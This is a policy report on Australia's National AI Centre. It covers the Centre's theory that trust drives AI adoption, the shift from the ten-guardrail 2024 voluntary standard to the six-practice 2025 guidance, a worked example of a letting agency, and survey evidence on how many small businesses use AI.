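# Australia's National AI Centre: trust, voluntary guidance and the adoption of AI by business

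## What the National AI Centre is and how its strategy is meant to work

The National AI Centre is the Australian government body that encourages businesses to use artificial intelligence (AI) and advises them on how to use it responsibly. The federal government founded it in 2021, and it has been part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources since July 2024. The Centre works with every sector, but according to the Australian Government Directory it concentrates on small and medium enterprises (SMEs), along with First Nations businesses, non-profit organisations and social enterprises. Its strategy rests on the claim that businesses earn trust by using AI responsibly, that trust leads to wider use of AI, and that wider use makes the economy more productive. The Centre carries out this strategy only by giving advice, which businesses are free to ignore.

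The National AI Centre says it aims for "practical uptake", by which it means moving organisations from curiosity about AI to experiments, and then to uses that add value. It publishes guidance, templates and examples of what other Australian firms have done. It brings industry groups and researchers together, introduces businesses to local AI suppliers, and surveys firms on how they use AI. It also supports the AI Adopt Centres, which help small businesses get started.

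The Centre has no regulatory powers. It cannot make rules, inspect businesses or fine them, and a business breaks no law by ignoring its website. Ministers decide whether Australia will have binding rules on AI, although the Centre now shares a department with some of the officials who advise them. Since 15 July 2026, a new office has been responsible for designing the rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes this office as coordinating across agencies. The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

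### From the science agency to the industry department

The Centre began in the 2021–22 federal budget, which put A$124.1 million into an AI Action Plan. Sadler reports in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* that A$53.8 million of this was for the Centre, over four years. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had wanted about twice as much for the whole plan.

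The government launched the Centre in late 2021 within Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, then science minister Melissa Price said the Centre would "drive early adoption of AI by our businesses" and lower the barriers that SMEs face by "connecting business with the talent, knowledge and tools to succeed". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched* records that the action plan also mentioned "trusted" AI, but the Centre's brief for small firms was to introduce them to organisations with the people and know-how they lacked.

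Stela Solar, the first director, started in January 2022 after ten years at Microsoft, where she had most recently led global sales and strategy for AI products. Her early themes included responsible AI, diversity and inclusion, according to CSIRO's *National AI Centre Frequently asked questions*. Responsible AI soon became the main theme. Solar wrote in *How responsible AI can give a competitive advantage to your business* that the Centre had spoken to 135 companies on a listening tour and that many of them asked for practical guidance.

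Solar and Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, launched the Centre's Responsible AI Network on 16 March 2023 with nine partners, including Standards Australia, the Tech Council of Australia and the Gradient Institute. According to CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023), the network offers guidance, learning modules and expert coaching on law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. "No country in the world has yet worked out responsible AI," Solar said at the time, and she hoped Australian firms could turn an early start into a competitive advantage. CSIRO's *Collaborating with the National AI Centre submission form*, from when the Centre was still at Data61, described its task as leadership in the responsible use of AI "to drive adoption and innovation", which made responsible use a means to adoption.

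The 2024 budget funded the Centre's move into the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Budget 2024-25* (2024) lists A$21.6 million over five years to bring in the Centre as the government's "flagship organisation for engaging with industry" and to set up an AI advisory body. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) gives the same amount over four years, within a package of A$39.9 million. The sum is less than half of the founding money, though the founding money was scheduled over four years and still had about a year to run. CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* confirms that the move took effect on 1 July 2024.

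Lee Hickin became director in early 2025. Like Solar, he came from Microsoft, a large seller of AI to the kinds of business that the Centre advises. He had worked there for 18 years over two stints, including five years as chief technology officer for Australia, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. He had also sat on the board of AI Verify, a Singaporean body, and on the New South Wales government's AI assurance committee.

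### Four links from guidance to productivity

An organisation's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to produce the result it wants. The steps below were reconstructed from separate statements by the Centre, its directors and ministers, and the numbering was added for this report.

1. Guidance leads to responsible practice. The assumption here is that firms want to use AI well and do not know how. Hickin (2026), in *A new front door for AI in Australia*, named "a lack of clarity about the right level of governance" as one of the biggest blockers that industry had described to the Centre. The remedy is correspondingly practical: a template for a company's AI policy, for instance, or a register in which it lists the AI tools it uses.

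2. Responsible practice earns the trust of owners, staff and customers. "Earning trust through responsible use is essential," Hickin says in the video that accompanies the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption*. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) makes trust a condition of using AI at all. An organisation needs a "social licence", which depends on whether the people with a stake in an AI system believe it to be trustworthy, and it can be confident of that licence only by "earning and maintaining the trust of stakeholders".

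3. Trust leads to adoption. "We need more people to use AI", said Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, "and to do that we need to build trust." The government had argued the same in January of that year, in its interim response to a public consultation on AI. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, quotes its warning that low public trust "acts as a handbrake on business adoption".

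4. Adoption raises productivity. Hickin speaks of AI "helping improve efficiency", and the National AI Centre describes its purpose as helping industry "unlock the economic benefits of AI". The word "productivity" itself comes from the parent department, whose formal goal in its *Portfolio Budget Statements 2024-25* (2024) is to support "economic growth, productivity and job creation".

These are statements of belief, and the support for them is uneven. The Centre writes in its full guidance that good governance "can help to build trust". *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page introducing the same material, states more strongly that an organisation that follows the guidance "will" build trust. Neither version cites a measurement.

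What people told the government gives some support to the idea that trust leads to adoption. But the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) lists low trust as one of several barriers, along with a lack of skills, poor IT infrastructure, shortage of money and uncertainty about regulation. Greater trust among customers will not lead a firm to adopt AI if it cannot afford the software or has nobody who can set it up.

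Ministers have mostly relied on forecasts of the economic gain from AI. Husic (2024), in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, expected AI to add between A$170 billion and A$600 billion to GDP, but such a wide range is little help in estimating what one more small business will gain by using a chatbot. Solar had more direct evidence from a survey of 200 businesses, which reported an average of A$361,000 in extra revenue for each AI project. However, extra revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity, and the firms that complete AI projects may well be the ones best placed to profit from them.

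By 2026 Hickin was speaking more of confidence than of trust. In NAB's *Australian businesses want AI training help, not hype*, he ties Australia's AI opportunity to more businesses having the "confidence and capability" to use the technology, and he repeats both words in *Building AI capability through collaboration* (Hickin, 2026). This claim differs from Husic's and describes a shorter route to adoption. Guidance makes business owners feel able to use AI, and they adopt it without customers needing to play a part.

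### Whose trust, and in what

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic is thinking of buying an AI tool that drafts patients' notes. The owner and the staff who will use the tool have to trust that it will not invent symptoms and that patients' records will not leak. Testing and training can build that kind of trust, and the Centre's advice is directly relevant to it.

The patients place their trust in the clinic. Most of them will never judge the software, but they may ask whether the clinic tells them about it and whether a person checks the notes. Good practice builds their trust only to the extent that they can see it. For example, a register of AI tools that the clinic doesn't share may make it safer without increasing trust among people outside it.

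The public's trust in AI and its oversight is a belief about the companies that build these systems and about whether anyone will step in when they cause harm. The clinic can do almost nothing to change that belief. Even if it follows every practice in the guidance, it can lose patients' goodwill because of a scandal at another firm.

Trust, adoption and responsible practice can move in different directions. An owner who trusts an AI tool too much will adopt it quickly and skip the checks. A clinic's patients may go on trusting it for reasons unrelated to AI. Customers' trust may hardly affect the decision to buy a tool they never encounter, such as one that suggests when to reorder stock, which the Centre's guidance gives as an example of lower-risk AI.

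Official wording switches between these meanings. In the full guidance, one benefit of the practices is that they build the confidence of "decision makers and leaders" to adopt AI at greater scale. On the department's web page, the corresponding benefit is to "build public confidence in adopting AI". It is much easier to see how a company's internal procedures would reassure its managers than the public.

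Husic's remark about trust referred to the public, who he said wanted to know that there were "protections in place if things go off the rails". He made it in September 2024, on the day the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the forerunner of the current guidance, and proposed mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties for high-risk AI. The voluntary standard was meant to give businesses certainty until those duties took effect. Under this approach, much of the trust was expected to come from law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 instead favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing law. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that the government moved away from that position in July 2026.

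Some of the Centre's partners never thought guidance was enough. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) belonged to the Responsible AI Network from the start, but when UTS (2023) welcomed the network, it called for legal protections that were "clear, up-to-date and vigorously enforced" as well as help for organisations. The Policymaker's *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?* proposes more spending on AI literacy, with public awareness campaigns run partly through the Centre. That would make public trust an aim in its own right and give the Centre, which was built to serve business, a much broader audience.

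### Why a government might advise small firms instead of legislating

The most obvious reason is the burden on SMEs, which, as Solar pointed out, are less likely than large companies to have data scientists or a budget for expert advice. The work of reading a new law and deciding whether it applies does not shrink in proportion to the number of staff. A bank could hand that work to its compliance team, but a shop owner might have to do it on weekends. There was broad agreement in submissions to the government's 2023 consultation that low-risk uses of AI should not carry onerous requirements.

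This is a good argument for sparing low-risk uses, but a weaker one for sparing small firms. The Centre's own example of a more dangerous system is a tool that ranks job applicants for interview. A recruitment agency with six employees can use such a tool, and the effect on a rejected applicant is the same as if the agency were large.

Guidance is also quick to change. The government published the voluntary standard in September 2024, and the Centre released a shorter replacement by October 2025 without needing to pass a bill. Baker McKenzie expects legislation for the binding standards that ministers announced in July 2026 to reach parliament in early 2027. Some submissions to the consultation warned that rules written too tightly around today's technology would work poorly as it advanced. Others suggested legislating for outcomes and setting out the technical detail elsewhere. If that works,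 the speed of changing guidance is a reason to use it for the technical detail, but not to use it instead of legislation.

Existing laws also apply to businesses that use AI. The Centre's guidance includes a table that matches AI risks to general laws. A company with an insecure AI system may face claims under privacy law or in negligence, and its directors may have failed in their duty of care and diligence. If its system gives customers misleading answers, the Australian Consumer Law may apply. So although the practices are voluntary, a business that ignores them can still end up in court. But much of this law takes effect after someone has been hurt. In its interim response, the government found that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur".

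The firms that most need voluntary guidance can ignore it, and may not know that they need it. In the Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey commissioned by the Centre, 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but Husic reported that this belief was correct in only 29 per cent of cases. Owners who wrongly believe this have little reason to look for guidance. Respondents to the consultation broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, and some added that firms which assess themselves will underestimate their risks.

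Solar answered that market pressure would provide some of the enforcement, because organisations that use AI responsibly would "stand out from the competition" and win market share. That could hold where customers can tell which firms are careful. Where they can't, a firm that pays for checks is at a financial disadvantage to a rival that skips them, and the Centre has no power to make the rival carry them out.

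## The voluntary guidance, from ten guardrails to six practices

The Centre's main advice to business is the Guidance for AI Adoption, which it released on 21 October 2025. It updates the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, which had also helped businesses prepare for laws the government was then proposing. The new guidance keeps most of the 2024 advice, but it is shorter, extends to companies that build AI, and gives more prominence to the benefits of using AI.

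### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) applied to every Australian organisation that builds or uses AI. The department wrote it mainly for deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to customers. Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers, and feedback to the department suggested that they needed guidance most. The department postponed the more technical advice for developers, which build or adapt AI systems, to a later version.

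The standard consisted of ten guardrails. In plain words, an organisation should:

1. decide who is accountable for AI, train its staff and publish these arrangements
2. identify risks and reduce them, and repeat this as its use of AI changes
3. protect its AI systems and know the source and quality of their data
4. test systems before using them and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that a person can oversee each system and step in
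6. tell people when AI affects a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when content comes from AI
7. give people a way to challenge how it uses AI and what results from it
8. exchange information about AI systems with its suppliers and business customers
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check whether it follows the guardrails
10. consult the people its AI affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

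The department set out 116 numbered actions under these headings. An organisation had to take up all ten guardrails to adopt the standard in full. Because most deployers buy their AI from someone else, the department also advised them on what to put in their supplier contracts.

Invented cases showed how this might work. In one, a company with 50 employees launches a sales chatbot within a week, without any checks, and it offers unauthorised discounts only to customers who say they are men. In another, a retailer considers facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The system is 99 per cent accurate, but with 300 visitors a day it could still misidentify three people daily. Staff then discover that accuracy falls to 95 per cent for some racial groups, and the retailer decides not to buy the system.

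The department said that following the standard would give businesses a competitive advantage, raise trust in their products and help them avoid financial loss and damage to their reputations. Businesses would also find it easier to operate abroad, because the guardrails followed international standards, and would learn what future legislation might look like.

### How closely the standard matched the proposed law

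The government proposed its mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI on the same day. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) also lists ten, and the first nine have the same headings as in the voluntary standard. The tenth would require a conformity assessment, a formal check to certify that an organisation complied with the other guardrails, instead of consultation with the people affected. The proposal still included consultation, but not as a separate guardrail.

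The mandatory and voluntary guardrails differed in some ways despite their matching headings. The mandatory ones would have covered only high-risk uses and general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, while the voluntary ones applied to any use of AI. The ninth mandatory guardrail would have required firms to give their records to the authorities on request. Developers training the largest general-purpose models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to tell the government they were doing so. A firm that followed the voluntary standard would have had much of the necessary paperwork in place but would still have needed the certificate.

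The department recommended the standard as preparation for the mandatory guardrails. *Responsible use of AI* (Read, Evans and colleagues, 2024), published by the law firm MinterEllison, gave organisations the same advice on the day the standard was released. The standard refers several times to records that firms might need for future conformity assessments. According to its legal notice, however, the publication "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025.

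### The Guidance for AI Adoption

The 2025 guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable; understand impacts and plan accordingly; measure and manage risks; share essential information; test and monitor; and maintain human control. It comes in two versions. One is the ten-page *Foundations*, which the National AI Centre wrote for organisations in the early stages of using AI. It contains 13 actions for "getting started" and 17 "next steps", which organisations can add as their use of AI grows.

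The 53-page *Implementation practices* is for technical experts and people who manage AI governance. It has 74 numbered actions, although many combine several tasks that were separate in 2024. The National AI Centre also offers a screening tool for deciding how much oversight each use of AI needs, a template for an AI policy and another for a register of AI systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has kept the 2024 standard online, with a note directing readers to the newer guidance.

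The long version includes the advice for developers that the department had promised in 2024. For example, the National AI Centre advises companies that build general-purpose models to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or provide dangerous information about chemical and biological weapons. It also advises developers to tell deployers about known risks and build in ways for people to intervene. Few Australian businesses will need the advice on the most capable models, since most of these come from overseas developers.

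The table below follows the Centre's mapping of the guardrails to the practices, with corrections. Some references in that mapping are to items that do not exist, probably because the numbers come from an earlier draft.

| 2024 guardrail | Main place in the 2025 guidance | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Practice 1, accountability | No instruction to publish the arrangements |
| 2. Risk management | Practice 3, risks | New advice on reporting serious incidents |
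| 3. Data and security | Practice 5, testing and monitoring | Content largely the same |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Practice 5, testing and monitoring | Less detail on passing a test and on audits; two record-keeping actions missing |
| 5. Human oversight | Practice 6, human control; also 1 and 5 | New advice on shutting systems down |
| 6. Informing people | Practice 4, sharing information | Separate guide to labelling AI-generated content |
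| 7. Challenging decisions | Practice 2, impacts | No heading of its own |
| 8. Information in the supply chain | Practice 4, sharing information; also 1 | More for developers to disclose |
| 9. Records | Practice 4, sharing information; also 3 and 5 | No heading of its own |
| 10. Consultation and fairness | Practice 2, impacts; also 3 and 4 | Fewer separate actions on fairness |

### What the Centre softened or left out

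Record keeping lost some of its original purpose, which in 2024 was to let outsiders check a firm's compliance. The long version still recommends a register detailed enough for "future conformance assessments", and test records that an external auditor could use. But it omits document version control and auditable monitoring logs, both of which were in the 2024 guardrail on testing. For both, the mapping refers readers to an introductory passage on record keeping that isn't there. The short version recommends that organisations document everything they do, but mainly so that they can review their own governance. A small firm that follows this advice may therefore keep records that an outsider couldn't use.

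More of the advice on challenging decisions survived. In the short version, setting up a complaints channel is among the first steps, and the organisation should be able to put things right if its AI has harmed someone. The long version adds advice on looking for patterns in complaints. But a manager who reads only the six headings won't learn that people should be able to challenge a decision. Explaining outcomes to the people affected comes later, among the "next steps", so a firm may invite complaints before it can explain why its software rejected someone. Under the proposed mandatory guardrail, firms would have had to give people enough information to make a challenge "meaningful and effective".

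The advice on testing became less strict. The 2024 standard told firms to set acceptance criteria for each harm they had identified, and to confirm that a system met all of them before using it. The 2025 version still recommends setting criteria and testing against them, but the final step is for the accountable person to authorise the system and record the reasons. This seems to allow firms to use a system that doesn't meet all the criteria. The Centre also dropped the advice that a system's developers should not lead its audits, although it still recommends independent reviews for higher-risk uses.

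The Centre reissued both versions on ai.gov.au in 2026 without changing the substance of the six practices. It kept the short version's wording and October 2025 date. In the long version, it changed the subtitle to *implementation guidance*, introduced some numbering mistakes and linked to its advice on labelling AI-generated content, which had been "forthcoming" in 2025.

### From "safety standard" to "adoption"

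The Centre says it rewrote the standard because industry wanted simpler advice. In its consultations during 2024 and 2025, technical experts and firms with more experience of AI found the standard useful. Most others, particularly SMEs, wanted more accessible advice that they could act on. This is plausible, since few small businesses have anyone who could work through 116 actions.

Some of the edits support a less favourable reading, that safety lost priority. The Centre left out the department's 2024 statement that the standard's main purpose was to protect people's safety and rights. It also removed the fictional retailer that decided against facial recognition, and a one-sentence warning against letting the benefits of AI obscure its risks. Under the new guidance, firms assessing a system's risks should also consider the consequences of not using it. That is reasonable, because a clinic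 that rejects a good diagnostic tool may harm its patients. But a wish for brevity doesn't explain why the Centre cut such a short warning and added a new reason to go ahead.

However, the Centre still states that the practices prioritise safety and the prevention of harm. It also added advice on reporting serious incidents to regulators or the public, planning how to shut systems down, and testing for dangerous capabilities. The 2024 standard had already promoted AI's contribution to the economy and the competitive advantage of using it responsibly, so the interest in adoption was not new.

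Overall, the safety advice became stronger for developers and weaker for small firms that stop at "getting started". These firms, which are the businesses the Centre mainly serves, can postpone both a full risk assessment of each use and training for the people who oversee the systems.

The reasons the Centre gives for following the advice also changed. They still include trust and confidence, but the Centre no longer presents the guidance as a preview of Australian legislation. It made this change six weeks before the government dropped the mandatory guardrails. Preparing for a law had given firms a reason to act even if their customers would never notice how carefully they used AI.

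### An example: a letting agency that ranks applicants

Suppose a letting agency with 12 staff receives 60 applications for a flat. It buys software that scores applicants on their income, employment and rental history, and ranks them for the property manager. The mandatory guardrails might well have covered this software, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources named access to housing in its proposed test for high-risk AI.

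The six practices are currently optional for the agency, but the general laws listed in the Centre's guidance may still apply. The agency would need to check whether the Privacy Act covers it, since the Act has traditionally exempted many small businesses. State tenancy laws may also limit what the agency can ask applicants.

1. Decide who is accountable. The National AI Centre suggests putting a senior person in charge of all the agency's AI, probably the owner in this case, and writing an AI policy from the template. As a next step, a named property manager would become responsible for the ranking software. The Centre lists no law that requires an AI policy, but company directors already have a duty to assess risks with care and diligence. The agency also can't expect to blame the software. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued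 that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, and the department noted that Australian customers have similar protections.

2. Understand impacts. The Centre's advice is to work out whom the software may affect, with particular attention to vulnerable people. A recent migrant may have no Australian rental history, for instance, and a parent returning from leave may have a gap in their income. The agency should also give applicants a way to challenge the result, such as a phone number they can call to have a person look again. This is only advice, but anti-discrimination law may apply if the ranking disproportionately excludes people because of their race, disability or family responsibilities.

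3. Measure and manage risks. The agency would start with the screening tool. The software should attract extra attention because it uses personal information and can have a serious effect on someone's life. A full risk assessment, which is a next step, might lead the agency to use the software only to check that applications are complete. The long version would also have it consider the alternative, in which staff rank all 60 applications themselves, more slowly and with biases of their own. No general law on the Centre's list requires this particular assessment. Privacy law may, however, require the agency to delete or de-identify applicants' information that it no longer needs.

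4. Share essential information. The Centre suggests recording the software in a register and telling applicants that the agency uses it. Existing law comes closest to the guidance here. Under the Australian Consumer Law, misleading statements about AI may be illegal, and so may silence about its use. The agency could be in trouble if its website promises that staff read every application when the manager opens only the top five. Privacy law may also require it to be open about how it handles personal information. The National AI Centre gives 10 December 2026 as the start date for specific transparency rules on some automated decisions.

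5. Test and monitor. The agency should ask the supplier for proof of testing, including whether the software works equally well for different groups. It should then run its own tests. It probably has too few applications for reliable statistics, and it may not know which applicants have a disability. It could instead enter pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as the source of income, and see whether the score changes. Privacy law may already require the agency to keep personal information accurate and secure. If the software turns out to be unfit for its purpose, the agency may have a claim against the supplier, provided that it counts as a consumer under the law.

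6. Maintain human control. The Centre recommends mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions, and whether someone gets a home is surely one of them. The property manager should be able to overrule the ranking, and staff should be able to process applications without the software if it fails. A review limited to the top five would do nothing for an applicant whom the software had wrongly placed fortieth. But reading all 60 applications closely would use up much of the time that the agency bought the software to save. The Centre lists no general law that requires such a review, so the agency can decide for itself how many to read.

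## Support for small business and what the surveys show

A small business such as the letting agency can get free help with the six practices from ai.gov.au, the AI Adopt Centres and, since July 2026, a telephone line. The National AI Centre also pays for surveys of how firms use AI and why some don't. The surveys suggest that many owners are wary of AI, but they do not show that the Centre's guidance changes what firms do, or that more trust would lead more firms to adopt AI.

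### Where the help comes from

The Centre runs ai.gov.au, a publicly funded website where it publishes its guidance, templates and survey results. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits*, part of the National AI Plan, the Centre worked with business.gov.au, the government's general website for businesses, to simplify its material so that even the smallest organisations could use it.

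The AI Adopt Centres are separate from the National AI Centre, despite the similar name. Under the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adopt Program*, the government offered grants of A$3 million to A$5 million over four years to establish up to five centres. Each grant covers at most half of a centre's eligible costs. The government lists four centres, which offer training, consultations and plans for introducing AI, mostly free of charge. One specialises in manufacturing and robotics, and another serves regional farming, forestry and fishing businesses. The free services are for SMEs in the priority sectors of the National Reconstruction Fund, a federal investment fund for industry, so a letting agency, for example, probably wouldn't qualify.

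Small businesses of every kind can ring a telephone line that SMEC AI, one of the AI Adopt Centres, built and runs under the AI Adopt program. SMEC AI launched the line at an event it co-hosted with the National AI Centre. *Confused about AI?* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the line works. The caller explains a problem to an AI voice agent, which asks questions, suggests general types of AI and sends a summary by text message. Callers can also book a time with SMEC AI's staff. SMEC AI takes no commission from the suppliers that the service mentions, according to *SMEC AI launches national line to aid SME AI adoption* (Tarre, 2026). The line probably suits owners who are curious about AI better than those who distrust it, because every call begins with an AI.

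The Centre is also working with the bank NAB on courses for small businesses and their staff. Hickin points out that SMEs in NAB's research rated their workforce's readiness at only 3.8 out of 10.

### How many small firms use AI

The Centre mainly measures adoption through the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey that the research company Fifth Quadrant runs for it. Each round covers at least 400 owners and decision makers at SMEs, and Fifth Quadrant weights the answers to match the national mix of industries, states and business sizes. Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports that 43 per cent of SMEs had adopted AI to some degree in the three months to February 2026, down from 45 per cent in the previous three months.

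That fall is too small to mean much. For a random sample of 400 firms and a share of 43 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 400), or about 4.9 percentage points either way. For a quarterly sample of about 1,200 firms, it is about 2.8 points. A comparison of two quarters combines the sampling error in both, so adoption would have to change by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Weighting widens these margins. The same caution applies to the rebound to 44 per cent in February, which Saadeldin calls the strongest result in several months.

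The rise is clearer over a longer period. McMahon (2025) reports 35 per cent from the same survey for July to September 2024, eight points lower. A separate survey by NAB gives no sign of rapid growth during 2026. NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) put the share of SMEs actively using AI at around 40 per cent in August 2026, and NAB (2026) lists 42 per cent from an earlier round.

Saadeldin also finds that more adopters now use AI across several parts of the business, while limited use is declining. She takes this to mean that firms tend to expand their use once they see the benefits. The Pulse can't establish that because it doesn't follow the same firms over time. According to the National AI Centre's *AI adoption in Australian businesses for 2025 Q1*, 400 different businesses answer each month. Some firms that made limited use of AI may have expanded it, while others may have stopped using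 AI.

### Why other surveys give such different figures

Official statistics show far less adoption. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* found that only about 11 per cent of small and micro businesses (fewer than 20 staff) reported using AI, and only 22 per cent of medium-sized firms did. Chance can't explain the gap, because the bureau surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses of all sizes, and neither can timing, because the Pulse already stood at 35 per cent at the start of that financial year. Part of the reason may be that the Pulse counts limited, one-off use as adoption. It is also an online survey, which may attract owners who are comfortable with technology.

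Treasury gave a much higher figure in its 2026 advice to the treasurer, Jim Chalmers. It told him that about two-thirds of businesses used AI, but fewer than one in ten did so to a significant extent. The Kyabram Free Press' *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* attributes the second figure to the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, and the first also matches the bank's findings. But the survey in the RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) covered only 105 firms, all medium-sized or large. Nearly 40 per cent of them made only minimal use of AI, typically an off-the-shelf assistant for tasks such as summarising emails. Treasury's figures therefore fit larger firms, but are weak evidence about the small ones that the Centre mainly serves.

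The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA), which represents small firms, used a stricter measure and found that just 14 per cent had integrated AI into their operations or services "in a meaningful way", according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*. The figure probably comes from a July 2025 survey by COSBOA and the Commonwealth Bank, which had 841 respondents according to Tse (2025), in *Small businesses remain optimistic despite high stress, report reveals*. An electrician who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement once a month could count towards the Centre's 43 per cent but is unlikely to count towards COSBOA's 14. The two figures can't be combined to estimate what share of the Centre's adopters have integrated AI, because the Pulse also includes medium-sized firms, which adopt it more often.

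At the other extreme, Deloitte found in research for Amazon, which sells AI services, that 65 per cent of small and medium businesses used AI. The share was 51 per cent for small businesses and 79 per cent for medium ones. The overall figure is halfway between the two, which suggests that Deloitte weighted both groups equally, although Australia has far more small businesses than medium ones.

| Source | Businesses covered | What counts | Share |
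|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Small and micro, under 20 staff | Reported use of AI in 2024–25 | About 11% |
| COSBOA | Small | Meaningful integration into operations or services | 14% |
| NAB | Small and medium | Active use | About 40% |
| SME AI Pulse | Small and medium | Any level of adoption | 43% |
| Deloitte | Small and medium | Any use | 65% |
| RBA | Medium and large | Any adoption | About two-thirds |

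### Why some owners stay away from AI

In the Pulse, SMEs that don't intend to adopt AI within 12 months give their reasons. About 65 per cent said they distrusted AI's decisions or strongly preferred to keep human control, and Saadeldin concludes that trust is the biggest barrier. Fifty-four per cent said AI was not relevant to their business. Saadeldin also writes that 19 per cent of SMEs did not know how to use AI, up two points from the previous quarter, but her charts show the reasons only for firms with no plans to adopt it. A quarter's sample had at most about 680 such firms, so this rise is also within the margin of error.

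The 65 per cent combines two different answers. An accountant who thinks chatbots get tax law wrong distrusts them, and might change her mind if she saw good test results. A chef who wants to write his own menus may believe a chatbot would do it well and still not want one, so better safeguards would make no difference to him.

Firms could give more than one reason. Since 65 per cent and 54 per cent add up to 119 per cent, at least 19 per cent of these firms must have cited irrelevance as well as trust or control. Even if those firms came to trust AI completely, they would still need to find a use for it.

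Saadeldin thinks the firms that call AI irrelevant mostly haven't seen examples from businesses like their own. Fewer than 30 per cent of firms in construction and in agriculture use AI, compared with more than half in health and education and in services. Her explanation is plausible for many of the firms that see no use for AI, but some owners will be right about their own business. A fencing contractor with little paperwork, for example, may have little to gain. For the rest, a demonstration at an AI Adopt Centre with experience in their industry is likely to help more than advice on accountability and testing.

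COSBOA's chief executive, Skye Cappuccio, says small business owners are short of time and often unsure where to start. She sees merit in the existing government programs but says they have not been enough to make a difference at scale.

### Confidence and practice in the Responsible AI Index

The Centre sponsors a second survey, which measures how responsibly organisations use AI. For the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI in their organisations. It scored each organisation out of 100 according to the responsible practices it had adopted. The average was 43, one point lower than in 2024.

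The share of organisations in the top group, "leading", rose from 8 to 12 per cent, while the share in the next group fell from 28 to 23 per cent. If the 2024 sample was about the same size as the 2025 sample, chance could explain either change. Fifth Quadrant also revised the Index in 2025 to match the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which makes small differences between the years harder to interpret.

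Many organisations were more confident than their practices justified. While 58 per cent had high confidence in their mechanisms for human control, only 23 per cent had introduced specific oversight measures. Similarly, 57 per cent were confident that they explained decisions and offered ways to object to them, but 30 per cent had set up a means of recourse. Only a quarter had clearly designated roles with responsibility for AI.

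Some of the gap may come from the questions, since a manager who can switch a system off might reasonably feel in control of it without having introduced any specific measure. But the managers reported on their own practices, and an outside inspection might well find fewer measures than they reported.

The gap between belief and practice was 49 points in the 2024 edition (78 per cent against 29) and 35 points for human oversight in 2025. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that firms have become more realistic, because the 2024 figures cover responsible use in general and the 2025 figures cover a single guardrail.

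Organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average, against 47 for those with at least 1,000. According to Fifth Quadrant's (2025) announcement of the results, 9 per cent of smaller businesses were in the leading group, compared with 21 per cent of large enterprises. The smallest group in these results starts at 20 employees, so they are a poor guide to a café with five staff. More encouragingly, organisations with high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, averaged 58, against 34 for those with very low-risk uses.

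### How far the evidence supports the Centre's strategy

No controlled test of the Centre's guidance seems to exist, so nobody knows how much it changes what firms do. The average score in the Index did not improve during the voluntary standard's first year. This is disappointing but not decisive, because firms new to AI may have pulled the average down while others improved. A controlled test would be fairly easy to run. An AI Adopt Centre with more applicants than places, for instance, could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the practices of the firms it admitted with those of the firms it turned away.

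The evidence that good practice earns customers' trust is even weaker, because neither of the Centre's surveys covers customers. In the Pulse, about half of the firms that use AI check its output before it affects a customer. Far fewer follow the practices that customers are most likely to notice, such as telling them about the use of AI or having a formal process for complaints. Likewise, only 19 per cent of organisations in the Index gave high priority to ways of challenging decisions.

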